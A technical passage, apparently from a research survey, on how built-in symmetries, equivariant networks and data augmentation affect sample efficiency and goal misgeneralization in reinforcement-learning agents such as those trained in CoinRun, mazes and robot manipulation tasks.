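where γ discounts later rewards. Suppose that the reward r and the transition probabilities p both have the symmetry. *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* works out what follows by writing the same equation for the transformed pair (g·s, g·a). The reward term doesn't change. The possible next states are the transformed versions of the original ones, with the same probabilities. The maximum runs over the same set of actions, because g only reshuffles them. So Q*(g·s, g·a), treated as a function of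 s and a, satisfies the original equation. As that equation has only one solution,

Q*(g·s, g·a) = Q*(s, a)

The best action in a transformed state is then the transformed best action from the original state. If several actions tie, the whole set of best actions transforms. Designers can therefore make the value network invariant and the policy network equivariant without ruling out the optimal solution.

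Building in a symmetry makes the learning problem smaller. If an agent moves on a ring of 40 positions with a reward at one of them, there are 1,600 combinations of agent position and reward position. But rotating the ring doesn't change the task, so an agent with this symmetry built in only needs to learn what to do at each of the 40 positions relative to the reward.

Mazouz and colleagues turned this into bounds on training. They count the episodes in which the agent's expected total reward is more than ε below the best possible. For episodes of H steps, with S states, A actions and at most C possible next states after each action, a known upper bound on this count grows in proportion to

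H² · C · S · A / ε²

leaving out logarithmic factors. They apply the bound to the quotient problem, with its one state per orbit. In one small example, C · S · A falls from 64 to 8. For a ring, the bound falls by a factor of |G|. Their lower bound, which limits what any algorithm can guarantee, also shrinks with the number of states and actions.

The general formula divides separately by the orbit sizes of states, actions and next states, which can overstate how much training data symmetry saves. In the simple case where the agent stores its values in a table, Cioba and colleagues instead count orbits of state–action pairs. Each orbit has at most |G| members, so the number of pairs can shrink by at most a factor of |G|. For instance, mirror symmetry in CoinRun halves the number of situations, but the agent still has to learn whether to go left or right in each remaining one.

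In experiments by Mazouz and colleagues, the benefit of equivariance depended strongly on the size of the problem. On a ring of 5 positions, the equivariant learner had no advantage, converging in 290 steps against 281 for the ordinary learner. On a ring of 20 it needed 617 steps against 1,444, and on a ring of 40 it needed 2,157 against 177,334. The last gap is a factor of 82, about twice what the ring bound predicts, while at 35 positions the factor was under 5. The jump is probably due more to the ordinary learner breaking down than to symmetry itself, since at 50 positions that learner never reached the required performance within its training budget.

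They also tested simulated Rubik's cubes. Both networks always solved the 2×2×2 cube. The equivariant network solved 81% of the 5×5×5 cubes, and the ordinary one solved 43%. A third method, canonicalization, rotates every cube to a standard orientation before passing it to an ordinary network. It did at least as well as the equivariant network, solving 84%.

Cioba and colleagues proved a similar saving for kernel methods, which estimate the value of a new situation from its similarity to earlier ones. They average the similarity measure over the group, so that a situation counts as similar to another if any rotated or mirrored version of it is. This lowers the bound on the total reward that the agent misses out on during training by a factor of |G|. They tested the method on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes, and on a task of placing eight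 units on an 8-by-8 board. The averaged version missed out on less reward in both, even when each episode of Frozen Lake had a new random layout. However, the measured gap did not always match the theory in short runs, and long runs are impractical because, without shortcuts, the method's running time grows with the fourth power of the number of episodes.

### Robots and games

The robot experiments in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used more realistic tasks. A simulated arm had to pull blocks together, pick up objects or open a drawer, and received one point for success. Its input was a depth image taken from above and centred on its gripper. If that image rotates, the arm's horizontal movement should rotate with it, but its vertical movement and the opening of its gripper should not change.

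The researchers first built quarter-turn symmetry into a network that learns Q* directly. It had 2.6 million parameters, compared with 3.9 million for a conventional network, but it learned faster and ended with more reward on all three tasks. They then built eighth-turn symmetry into a method with a separate actor and critic. The conventional methods seemed unable to learn object picking or drawer opening, even though every method also trained on four randomly rotated copies of each experience. The results are averages of only four runs. The setup also suits the method, because the symmetry would no longer hold exactly if the camera looked from the side or the arm appeared in the image.

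Designers can also build in more symmetry than they intended. If the last layer of the value network sums its features over all rotations, the sum can stay the same when some features turn and others don't. In the worst case, such a network couldn't tell a movement towards the block from a movement away from it. The researchers avoided this by taking a maximum instead of a sum.

For walking robots, the natural symmetry is left–right reflection. In *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 27 movable joints. After the same amount of training, the equivariant controller missed its commanded speed by an average of 9.85 cm/s, compared with 16.43 cm/s for a standard one. A controller whose training only penalised asymmetry missed it by 13.91 cm/s. The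 standard controller also limped, with average steps of 0.13 m on one foot and 0.25 m on the other. The study measured accuracy after a fixed amount of training, so it doesn't show how much data the symmetry saved.

An older result suggests that the advantage can be temporary. Mondal, Nair and Siddiqi (2020), in *Group Equivariant Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained equivariant and ordinary agents on two arcade games. In Snake, whose square board is symmetric under all eight rotations and reflections, the equivariant agent earned 30% more reward after 3,000 episodes with 90% fewer parameters. In Pacman, where the maze as a whole has only mirror symmetry, the equivariant agent started slightly ahead, but the ordinary agent caught up after enough training.

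### Does the advantage last at scale?

Whether plain networks always catch up matters for large models. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that building human knowledge into a system helps at first but eventually loses to general methods with more computation. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the success of language models built on general-purpose transformers fits this view. Two studies have tested this view for symmetry by fitting power laws. If the error falls in proportion to 1/C^γ, where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, a larger exponent γ means that the error falls faster as computation increases.

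Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, compared two transformers on predicting how rigid objects move and collide. One had the symmetries of three-dimensional space built in. Over budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, they found

error (plain) = 1.03 / C^0.268

error (equivariant) = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network's error was about half the plain network's at every compute budget. Its scaling exponent is slightly smaller, so the two fitted curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations if extrapolated, but the exponents' uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the curves could be parallel. When data were scarce, training the plain network on transformed copies closed the gap in data efficiency, but only after thousands of passes over the data.

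Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found instead that the advantage grows. They trained networks on 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. By their formula, a plain network with a million parameters needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations for one pass through these data. They scaled up from roughly a million parameters until the model filled a single 40 GB graphics processor.

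| Network | Geometric information it works with | Exponent for computation | Exponent for data | Error left after 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | relative positions, no built-in rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 0.31 | 72% |
| EGNN | vectors | 0.173 | 0.39 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles | 0.255 | 0.50 | 56% |
| eSEN | higher-order geometric quantities | 0.403 | 0.75 | 40% |

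The pattern also held when they measured training time in hours. Brehmer and colleagues had counted only idealised operations, which doesn't account for equivariant networks often using hardware inefficiently. Neither adding a penalty for asymmetry to the plain network's training nor training it on rotated copies improved its exponent for computation.

It is less clear that symmetry explains the results in the table. The last three networks all respect rotations exactly, yet their exponents for computation range from 0.173 to 0.403. They differ in how much geometric information they carry from layer to layer and in many other design choices. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, makes the same point about NequIP, an earlier network that matched a rival's accuracy with 133 training examples instead of 133,500. That comparison was a best case on one system, and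 the two networks had different architectures. In a more controlled test, NequIP's error fell faster as training data increased when its internal features could rotate than when they were all invariant. Because both versions had the symmetry, the test measured the benefit of carrying it through the network and could not show the benefit of having it at all.

Shen and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They split the error of plain networks trained on rotated molecules into a part due to imperfect symmetry and a part that would remain after averaging the predictions over all rotations. Within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, imperfect symmetry accounted for less than 2% of the error, though in one task its share later rose to about 6% under some conditions. If so little of the error comes from asymmetry, the large gains that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured must come mostly from something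 else about the equivariant networks, such as better features. Equivariant networks can also be 10 to 100 times slower to run, so a plain network might achieve a lower error in the same time.

But a plain network learns the symmetry only as well as its data cover it. Wang trained plain networks on a limited range of orientations and found that 313 times the parameters and 16 times the data did not bring them close to exact equivariance. This shortfall may hardly affect error on familiar inputs, but it matters a great deal for the argument that a symmetry excludes a proxy goal in unfamiliar orientations.

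More recent work has narrowed the question but not settled it. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), on particle physics, compares each type of network at its own best split between model size and data. By that comparison, symmetry is worth building in if it reduces error more than the same computation would when used for a less demanding network and more data. *The Symmetry Budget* (2026) considers symmetries that hold only approximately. In its main theoretical setting, full equivariance is best up to a critical number of training examples, beyond which imposing no symmetry is best. Keeping an approximate symmetry in a large model to shape its goal would therefore reduce accuracy beyond that point.

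### Faster learning and the goal

These results don't show that an agent that needs fewer examples has understood the task better or is more likely to have learned the intended goal. The bound that Mazouz and colleagues derived concerns only reward, so in CoinRun's training levels it applies equally to an agent trying to reach the end wall and one trying to reach the coin. Mirror symmetry might halve the number of levels the agent needs, but the agent could still learn to run to the wall.

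Saving data could make goal misgeneralization worse. Suppose that one CoinRun training level in a thousand has a randomly placed coin. Levels like these made the coin matter more to Langosco and colleagues' agent. An agent trained on 100,000 levels sees about 100 of them. If its designers stop at 50,000 because the symmetric network is already earning full reward, it sees about 50. The network in effect also learns from their mirror images, but a mirror image does not show the coin at a new height or a new distance from the wall. None of the studies here measured whether seeing fewer of these levels affects the goal the agent learns.

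One experiment in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to testing for goal misgeneralization. The researchers trained robot arms on objects in a single fixed orientation, such as a drawer that always faced the same way, and tested them on random orientations. During training, "pull in this direction" and "open the drawer" earned the same reward. At test, the equivariant arm handled the new orientations, but the conventional ones did not. The conventional arms may have learned to pull in a fixed direction, which would be a proxy goal, or they may have been unable to handle unfamiliar images. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it recorded only reward, which would be low in either case.

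## Whether a symmetric architecture changes which goal is learned

To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to record where the agent goes as well as how much reward it earns. Researchers could train two agents, one with a built-in symmetry and one without, on levels where a proxy goal earns full reward. They would then move the intended goal away from the proxy and count how often each agent competently pursues the proxy instead. They could use the mazes and platform levels that Langosco and colleagues built, whose code other researchers have already reused. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. The closest evidence comes from tests of game-playing agents on rotated or newly generated levels, and from an experiment on image classifiers.

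### Rotated levels and new levels

DeepMind's MuZero agent learns a model of its environment and plans by searching through imagined moves. In *Equivariant MuZero*, Deac, Weber and Papamakarios (2023) built quarter-turn symmetry into the agent's networks. They proved that if every network in the agent is equivariant, the moves the search produces are equivariant too. They trained their agent on five mazes of a small Pac-Man-like game and tested it on rotated copies of those mazes and on unfamiliar ones. Their agent earned the same reward on the rotated mazes as on the originals, while the ordinary MuZero did much worse on both the rotated and the unfamiliar mazes. The differences shrank when all the agents trained on at least 20 times as many mazes.

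The symmetry mattered most in the encoder, which turns the screen into the agent's internal representation. When Deac and colleagues replaced the equivariant encoder with an ordinary one, performance fell to the level of ordinary MuZero. Doing the same to the policy network hardly changed performance.

None of this is direct evidence about which goal an agent learns, because an agent with a proxy goal that rotates with the maze would have scored just as well.

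The agents that ran past the coin in 2022 already had a partly symmetric architecture. Their network, Impala-CNN, has 15 convolutional layers, which treat every position in an image alike. But after the last of these, the network "flattens" its feature maps into a list of the values at every position, and the next layer has separate weights for each value. To that layer, cheese at the top right and cheese at the bottom left are different inputs, so the network has to learn about them separately. In the smallest version, the layer after the flattening contains 84% of the network's 626,256 parameters.

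Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, replaced the flattening with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average. They got the idea from a programming mistake that removed nearly all the weights in the layer after the flattening, yet the agent still played well. On new levels of the 16 Procgen games, their largest network scored 17% higher than Impala-CNN and had 35% fewer parameters. When they shifted the characters in one game, Bigfish, by a few pixels at a time, the agent's move probabilities changed a lot with Impala-CNN and much less with the new network.

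The gains were largest in games where the view is not centred on the agent, so tolerance to shifts is a plausible cause. The same change also removed most of the network's weights, which could also explain the gains.

The test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the coin in CoinRun was still at the end of the level, and an agent that ran to the wall would have received the maximum score. CoinRun is also one of the few games in which the old network did better, at least early in training. The camera in CoinRun follows the character, so the character stays at the same point on the screen.

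By the survival criterion, perfect shift invariance would hardly have helped with the proxies seen in 2022. A shift moves the whole level, including the coin and the wall. "Move right" requires the same button wherever the picture sits, so it is shift-invariant. "Go to the top right corner of the maze" also survives, because the corner moves with the maze and a network can recognise the corner by its walls. Shift invariance excludes only rules that depend on position on the screen, such as "at this spot on the screen, go up".

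### How convolutional networks recover position

Even that exclusion requires a shift-invariant network, and standard convolutional networks are not shift-invariant, partly because of how they handle the edges of an image. Suppose a filter copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour in a row of five pixels. To output five values, the network pads the row with a zero at each end. If only the last pixel is bright, the output is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, and its maximum is 1. If only the first pixel is bright, its copy would land one place to the left of the row, where there is no output, so the maximum is 0. Taking the maximum over all positions is meant to discard position, but here the result depends on which end the bright pixel is at.

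Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that a network with a single convolutional layer can use this effect to tell perfectly whether an identical patch is at the top left or the bottom right of an image. Deeper networks can do this far from the edges, because each layer carries the border's influence further inwards. ResNet-18, a common image network, could still do it with a 128-pixel border around the scene. In the 224-by-224 images that such networks usually process, every pixel is within 112 pixels of an edge.

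*Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports that zero padding gives a network more information about position than the usual alternatives of reflecting the image at its edges, repeating the outermost pixels or wrapping the image around. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) shows how position survives even global pooling, because the network encodes it in which channels are active. Trumpp and colleagues' network may therefore still have some access to position. Zero padding also affects image generators. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), the mathematical model of such a generator treats corner, edge and interior patches differently, because the zeros in a patch show how close it is to the border.

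Subsampling can also break a network's built-in shift symmetry. To save computation, most networks keep only every second value at some layers. If a network keeps the first and third values of the row 0, 1, 0, 0, it gets 0, 0. If the bright pixel moves one step to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 1, 0 and the network gets 0, 1. The second row is the mirror image of the first, so careless subsampling can also break a built-in mirror symmetry. Blurring before subsampling reduces the problem. When Kayhan and van Gemert combined blurring with a better treatment of the borders, a ResNet-34 gave two shifted copies of an image the same label 91.5% of the time, up from 87.6%.

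Kayhan and van Gemert's most relevant experiment tests whether the leak changes what a network learns. Each image showed a red block and a green block on a black background, and the task was to say which was on the left. In training, the blocks were near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was, so height was a perfect proxy for the answer. They trained small networks that differed only in border handling, then tested them on images with the heights as in training and on images with the heights swapped.

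| Border handling | Shift-invariant on this task? | Accuracy, heights as in training | Accuracy, heights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | no | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Usual zero padding | no | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | yes | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding, so that every filter weight meets every pixel | yes | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy of 0.2% means the network had learned the proxy almost perfectly. The networks in the last two rows could not use height and had to learn the order of the colours. This is the clearest case of an architectural symmetry determining which of two equally rewarded rules a network learns, though the network is a classifier and the symmetry was designed to remove the proxy.

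On images like those in training, the best shift-invariant network in the table scored 10 points lower than the leaky ones. A designer who chose the architecture with the highest accuracy on held-out images of this kind would have picked a network that had learned the wrong rule.

### Colour channels, shapes and earlier goals

A symmetry usually leaves several goals possible, and the network's other biases determine which one it learns. For example, Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained to reach a yellow line in a maze, later preferred a yellow gem to a red line, apparently because colour influenced it more than shape. To find the cause, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*).

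The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made line-shaped objects vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After the objects were redrawn so that they always stayed visible, most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

This happens because the agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and it earns the same reward in each case. In a maze with a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to value colour. A green line looks to it exactly like the yellow line from training, so it goes to the line instead of the gem and seems to value shape.

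The grid an agent relied on varied with the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of levels. The agents split about evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. An agent's preference between those two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a tighter relationship, and some agents did not fit the explanation at all, including one that ranked the green line first, the red line second and the yellow gem last. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line, so checking a handful of agents would probably have missed it.

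A symmetry could remove part of this arbitrariness. Suppose the designers make the network invariant to swapping red and green on the objects. The swap turns a red line into a green one, so the agent can no longer favour one over the other. Yellow does not change, so the agent must also treat a choice between a yellow gem and a red line exactly as it treats a choice between a yellow gem and a green line. The symmetry does not determine whether it chooses the gem or the line. If the designers instead swap the colours of the whole image, the walls and the mouse may change colour too. The network could then distinguish a swapped image from an ordinary one and keep its old preference, just as it could use an upright drawing of the mouse to get around rotation symmetry.

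Brown and Young found a different bias in their mazes, where 12 agents usually followed shape more than colour. These were among 298 agents trained to reach objects that combined a colour with a shape, then given a choice between objects in 276 pairings. The conclusions about shape and colour come only from these 12, each trained to reach a single kind of object with no distracting object in the maze. Crosses attracted them most, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, attracted them least. Across all 298 agents, preferences were fairly coherent. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairings held back for testing.

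Brown and Young summarised the bias in a table of similarities between features, which they fitted to the agents' choices. If s(o, g) is the fitted similarity between an object o and the training goal g, their model gives the object this share of the value that the agent places on the goal:

s(o, g) / s(g, g)

The formula assumes that the agent starts out valuing nothing. For an agent trained on a red cross, it gives a blue cross 63% of the goal's value and a red diamond only 29%, which implies a clear preference for shape. For an agent trained on a red diamond, it gives a blue diamond and a red cross about 42% each, and the real agent mostly followed colour. The preference for shape over colour therefore depends on which shape the agent was trained on.

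Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. Another 96 agents, also without distracting objects, trained on one object and then trained again, usually on a different one. One that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it much less about the new feature. An agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

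A symmetry can block such a leftover only if it erases the feature involved. A network invariant to recolouring could still have kept its attraction to diamonds, though not to blue. Brown and Young used one architecture and one random seed per agent. Given the colour-channel results, a single seed is weak evidence about any particular agent, but the averages over many agents are more reliable.

### Recolouring the yellow line

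Suppose designers build in invariance to recolouring the objects in a maze, then train the agent to reach a yellow line. Whether the invariance helps depends on which goal they want the agent to learn.

If the intended goal is "line", the symmetry helps. Training on yellow lines is now equivalent to training on lines of every colour, so the agent can't learn "go to yellow things" or any other goal that depends on colour. It might still choose the gem, because "go to whatever object is in the maze" is also invariant to recolouring and earns full reward when the line is the only object.

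If the intended goal is "yellow", the same symmetry prevents the agent from learning it. Suppose one maze has a yellow gem on the left and a red line on the right, and a second maze has the two colours exchanged. The invariant agent must make the same moves in both. If it goes left, it reaches the yellow object in the first maze and the red one in the second. If the two mazes are equally common, it will be right half the time, regardless of training.

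The mistake would not show up in the original training mazes, because the agent reaches every yellow line and earns full reward whether the designers meant "line" or "yellow". The training data are consistent with both goals, so the designers decide between them when they choose the symmetry.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, worked out what a mismatched symmetry costs. Let f be the true answer that a network should learn, x an input that occurs in the data, and g a transformation that the network respects. Building in the symmetry is then

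- correct at x if g·x also occurs and f(g·x) = g·f(x)
- incorrect at x if g·x also occurs but f(g·x) ≠ g·f(x)
- extrinsic at x if g·x never occurs.

Their example is a network that reads digits and ignores half-turns. The symmetry is correct for a 0. It is incorrect for a 6, because an upside-down 6 is a 9. It is extrinsic for a 4, because an upside-down 4 is not a digit.

An invariant classifier has to give every member of an orbit the same label. The best it can do is choose the label that covers the most data and get the rest wrong. If p(x) is the probability of input x, its error is therefore at least

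Σ_orbits min_y Σ_{x in orbit, f(x) ≠ y} p(x)

A mirror-invariant classifier must give both inputs in a mirror-image pair the same label. For example, four inputs might form two such pairs. The inputs in the first pair have probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 and different true labels, while those in the second pair share a true label. The classifier does best on the first pair by giving both inputs the label of the more common one, and it can label the second pair correctly. Its error is therefore at least 0.3, however large the network is and however long it trains.

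The bound predicts real errors reasonably well. On printed digits, a network that ignores rotations and reflections should reach at most 90% accuracy because it confuses 6 with 9. The actual network reached 92.5%, perhaps because the two digits differ slightly in some fonts, while an ordinary network reached 96.6%. In another test, a simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. A mirror-symmetric robot can't do this reliably because it can't tell left from right. When Wang and colleagues mixed this task with a stacking task that does have mirror symmetry, the robot's success rate closely followed the predicted maximum.

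Extrinsic symmetry can help or harm. In a variant of the sorting task, the two sides of the table had different shades of grey, so no mirrored scene occurred in the data. A mirror-symmetric network could in principle succeed by using the shades to tell the sides apart, but it succeeded only 71.5% of the time. An ordinary network, which could tell left from right directly, succeeded 99.5% of the time.

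This theory assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution. Goal misgeneralization arises when they don't, and a symmetry can then change category between training and use. The mouse never sees quarter-turned mazes in training, so rotation symmetry is extrinsic there, yet those unseen copies rule out "go to the top right". Recolouring is also extrinsic when every training maze contains only a yellow line, and the error bound on those mazes is zero. But if the intended goal is "yellow" and the agent later meets the two mazes with exchanged colours equally often, the symmetry becomes incorrect and the bound rises to 0.5.

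### Relaxing the symmetry

For an agent, the damage from a wrong symmetry can spread, because the value of each situation depends on the situations that follow it. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* puts a limit on this damage. Take the real environment and the symmetric one that results from averaging its rewards and transitions over the group. For each state and action, let ε_R be the difference between the two rewards and ε_P the difference between the two sets of transition probabilities. If V_max is the largest possible value of a state, the error from a single step is at most

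δ(s, a) = ε_R(s, a) + 2γ·V_max·ε_P(s, a)

and the optimal values in the two environments differ by at most max δ / (1 − γ). With a discount γ of 0.99, a mismatch of 0.1 in the reward at a single place can distort values by as much as 10.

The usual remedy is approximate equivariance, in which the architecture favours the symmetry but can depart from it. Park, Bhatt and colleagues took this approach in *Approximate Equivariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). According to *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, approximately equivariant networks handle broken symmetries better than strictly equivariant ones. But they loosen the symmetry everywhere, including where it holds, so they can lose some of the data savings, and they can become unstable when the symmetry fails in many places.

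The alternative proposed there is to drop the symmetry only where it fails. The agent trains two models to predict what happens next, one equivariant and one unconstrained. Where their predictions differ unusually much, a learned switch λ changes from 0 to 1, and the agent uses an unconstrained value estimate Q_N instead of the equivariant estimate Q_E:

Q(s, a) = (1 − λ(s, a))·Q_E(s, a) + λ(s, a)·Q_N(s, a)

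If the switch is correct everywhere, the error bound is zero. In grid worlds, simulated walking and robot manipulation, this method outperformed both strictly and approximately equivariant agents.

Both remedies target reward, and their effect on goals is less reassuring. An approximately equivariant mouse trained with cheese only at the top right can break the symmetry and learn "go to the top right" without losing reward. Only the architecture's remaining preference for symmetry discourages this. The switch should do better here, because both predictors can fit the training mazes, so they should agree and the symmetry stays in force. But for the same reason, the switch can't correct a wrong symmetry that training never exposes. If the designers want the agent to seek yellow things and the mazes contain only yellow lines, a predictor that ignores colour forecasts every reward correctly.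 The two predictors would start to disagree only once the agent trained on mazes where the yellow object and the line were different objects.

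## Data augmentation and training levels that separate goal from proxy

Designers can change what the agent trains on instead of building a symmetry into the network. They can add transformed copies of its training examples or create levels where the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour. Both approaches work with any architecture, but what the agent learns depends on the examples and may not hold in situations they don't cover.

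### Averaging the loss over an orbit

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error on the training data. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the error of a network f on an input x whose correct answer is y. Data augmentation with a symmetry group G minimizes the average over transformed copies instead:

(1/n) Σ_i (1/|G|) Σ_g ℓ(f(g·x_i), y_i)

where i runs over the n training examples. If the answer should change with the input, as a move in a maze should, g·y_i replaces y_i. In practice, the training program picks a random transformation each time it uses an example, and many passes over the data approximate the inner average. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) describes this as a feasible way to learn approximately from whole orbits without computing or storing them. Researchers also augment preference data for reward models and prompts for language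 models.

Suppose a network's errors on the four orientations of a maze are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the training set contains only one orientation, chosen at random, the measured error could be any of these. If it contains all four, the measured error is always their average, 0.4. The four orientations form an orbit, the set of transformed versions of one example. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) splits the variance of the measured error into variance within orbits and variance across them, and shows that averaging over each orbit removes the variance within orbits.

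That result assumes the data already have the symmetry, so that every version of an input is equally common. In that case, augmentation only reduces noise. In Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment, the cheese was always at the top right, so the data lacked the symmetry. Adding rotated copies would have changed which policies earn full reward, which is why augmentation is useful against a proxy goal. As with a built-in symmetry, the copies would rule out "go to the top right" but not "go to the corner opposite the start".

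Unlike a built-in symmetry, augmentation constrains the network only on the examples it supplies. If the cheese later appears in the middle of a maze, an equivariant mouse must make corresponding moves in all four orientations of the maze, while one trained with augmentation may head for the cheese in one orientation and for a corner in another. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) cites proofs that the average of an ensemble of networks trained on perfectly augmented data is equivariant everywhere, but that guarantee doesn't extend to a single network.

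### Changing how the game looks

Early work on augmentation for game-playing agents aimed to raise scores on new levels. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that flipping a game screen without also swapping "left" and "right" gives the agent misleading feedback.

They found a second problem, which affects even harmless transformations. The training algorithm they used, PPO, weights each recorded action by how likely the current policy is to take it compared with the policy that took it. If the current policy sees a transformed screen and the earlier one saw the original, this ratio can be arbitrarily wrong. Their method, DrAC, uses only original screens to learn from reward and adds two penalties for reacting to a transformation t:

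G_π = KL[ π(a | s) ‖ π(a | t(s)) ]

G_V = ( V(s) − V(t(s)) )²

The first penalty applies to the policy and uses KL, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The second applies to the value estimate. Raileanu and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and chose the best of eight transformations for each game. On new levels, DrAC scored 38% higher on average than standard training, compared with 31% higher for the same approach without the penalties. The first penalty requires the policy to be invariant, which suits crops and colour changes. For mirror images, it would have to compare π(a | s) with π(g·a | g·s).

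In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) passed most training screens through a convolutional layer whose random weights changed at every training iteration. This scrambles colours and textures but leaves the layout recognisable. On CoinRun levels with unfamiliar backgrounds and objects, their agent collected the coin 58.7% of the time, compared with 39.8% for an agent whose training screens had random patches covered.

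But the coin was at the far right in every level, so an agent that ran to the end would have scored just as well as one that sought the coin. Scrambling colours can't change this, because the coin stays in the same place. "Go right" therefore meets the survival criterion under any change that affects only appearance.

Such changes do work against proxies based on appearance. Lee and colleagues also trained image classifiers on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested them on dark dogs and bright cats. An ordinary network got 40.3% right, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it relied on brightness. With random filters, accuracy rose to 84.4%.

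### Moving the coin

When designers mirror a level, they can work out the correct moves by mirroring the old ones. But if they move the coin from the end wall to a ledge halfway along, no simple formula gives the new route from the old moves, so the agent has to play the new level and learn from the reward. Designers can therefore use this method only if they can edit the levels and the reward function is still right in the edited ones. They also have to know that the goal is to reach the coin wherever it is.

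A small share of levels that separate goal from proxy can be enough to reduce misgeneralization. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels (2,000 levels in a training set of 100,000), the agent missed it far less often in testing, and larger shares helped more.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network and training algorithm, and varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Training with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in it. Their program placed coins at intervals of 10% of the level's length, so this setting had three positions, at 80%, 90% and 100%. About two-thirds of the training levels therefore had the coin away from the end, a much larger share than 2%, but never by more than 20% of the level's length.

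The proxy was harder to remove in the maze than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese anywhere in a region at the top right during training and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Training with larger regions improved results on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This may be because going to the top right of a small region and then looking for the cheese wastes few steps, so the agent loses little reward. The maze and CoinRun experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to test this explanation.

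A single well-chosen training case can rule out a wrong goal, as an example from Shah and colleagues shows. An assistant that books flights infers a traveller's preferences from past choices, as weights on the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night. The true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so the traveller dislikes all three. In both training cases the traveller chose the only non-stop flight, and the weights 1, −5 and 2 explain this equally well, although they imply a liking for expensive night flights. A third case could offer two non-stop flights, one by day at a price of 5 and one at night at a price of 8. The true weights give scores of −5 and −11, so the traveller takes the day flight. The wrong weights give 5 and 10, so they predict the night flight and are ruled out by the traveller's choice.

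The timing of the separating levels may matter too, since the agents Brown and Young trained kept preferences from earlier goals. If two successive goals shared a feature, reversing their order could significantly change what the agent finally preferred. Brown and Young didn't test separating levels, but their results suggest that it's better to mix them in from the start than to use them to correct a trained agent.

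### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

If few training levels separate the goal from the proxy, an agent can pursue the proxy and still do well in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved this with the total reward in each level scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a share α of the training levels separates the goal from the proxy, and training finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no reward in the other levels and at most 1 in each separating level, so it loses at most α on average. If α ≤ ε, training could therefore return that policy. For example, this could happen if one level in a hundred is a separating level and training gets within 0.02 of the best average reward.

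Their remedy changes the objective. Instead of maximizing average reward, the designers look for the policy with the smallest regret (shortfall from the best achievable reward) in its worst level:

min_π max_θ G_R(π; θ)

where G_R(π; θ) is the regret of policy π in level θ under the intended goal. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal everywhere and has zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level, however rare that level was in the original training data. It can't ignore the intended goal in any level where doing so would cost more than ε.

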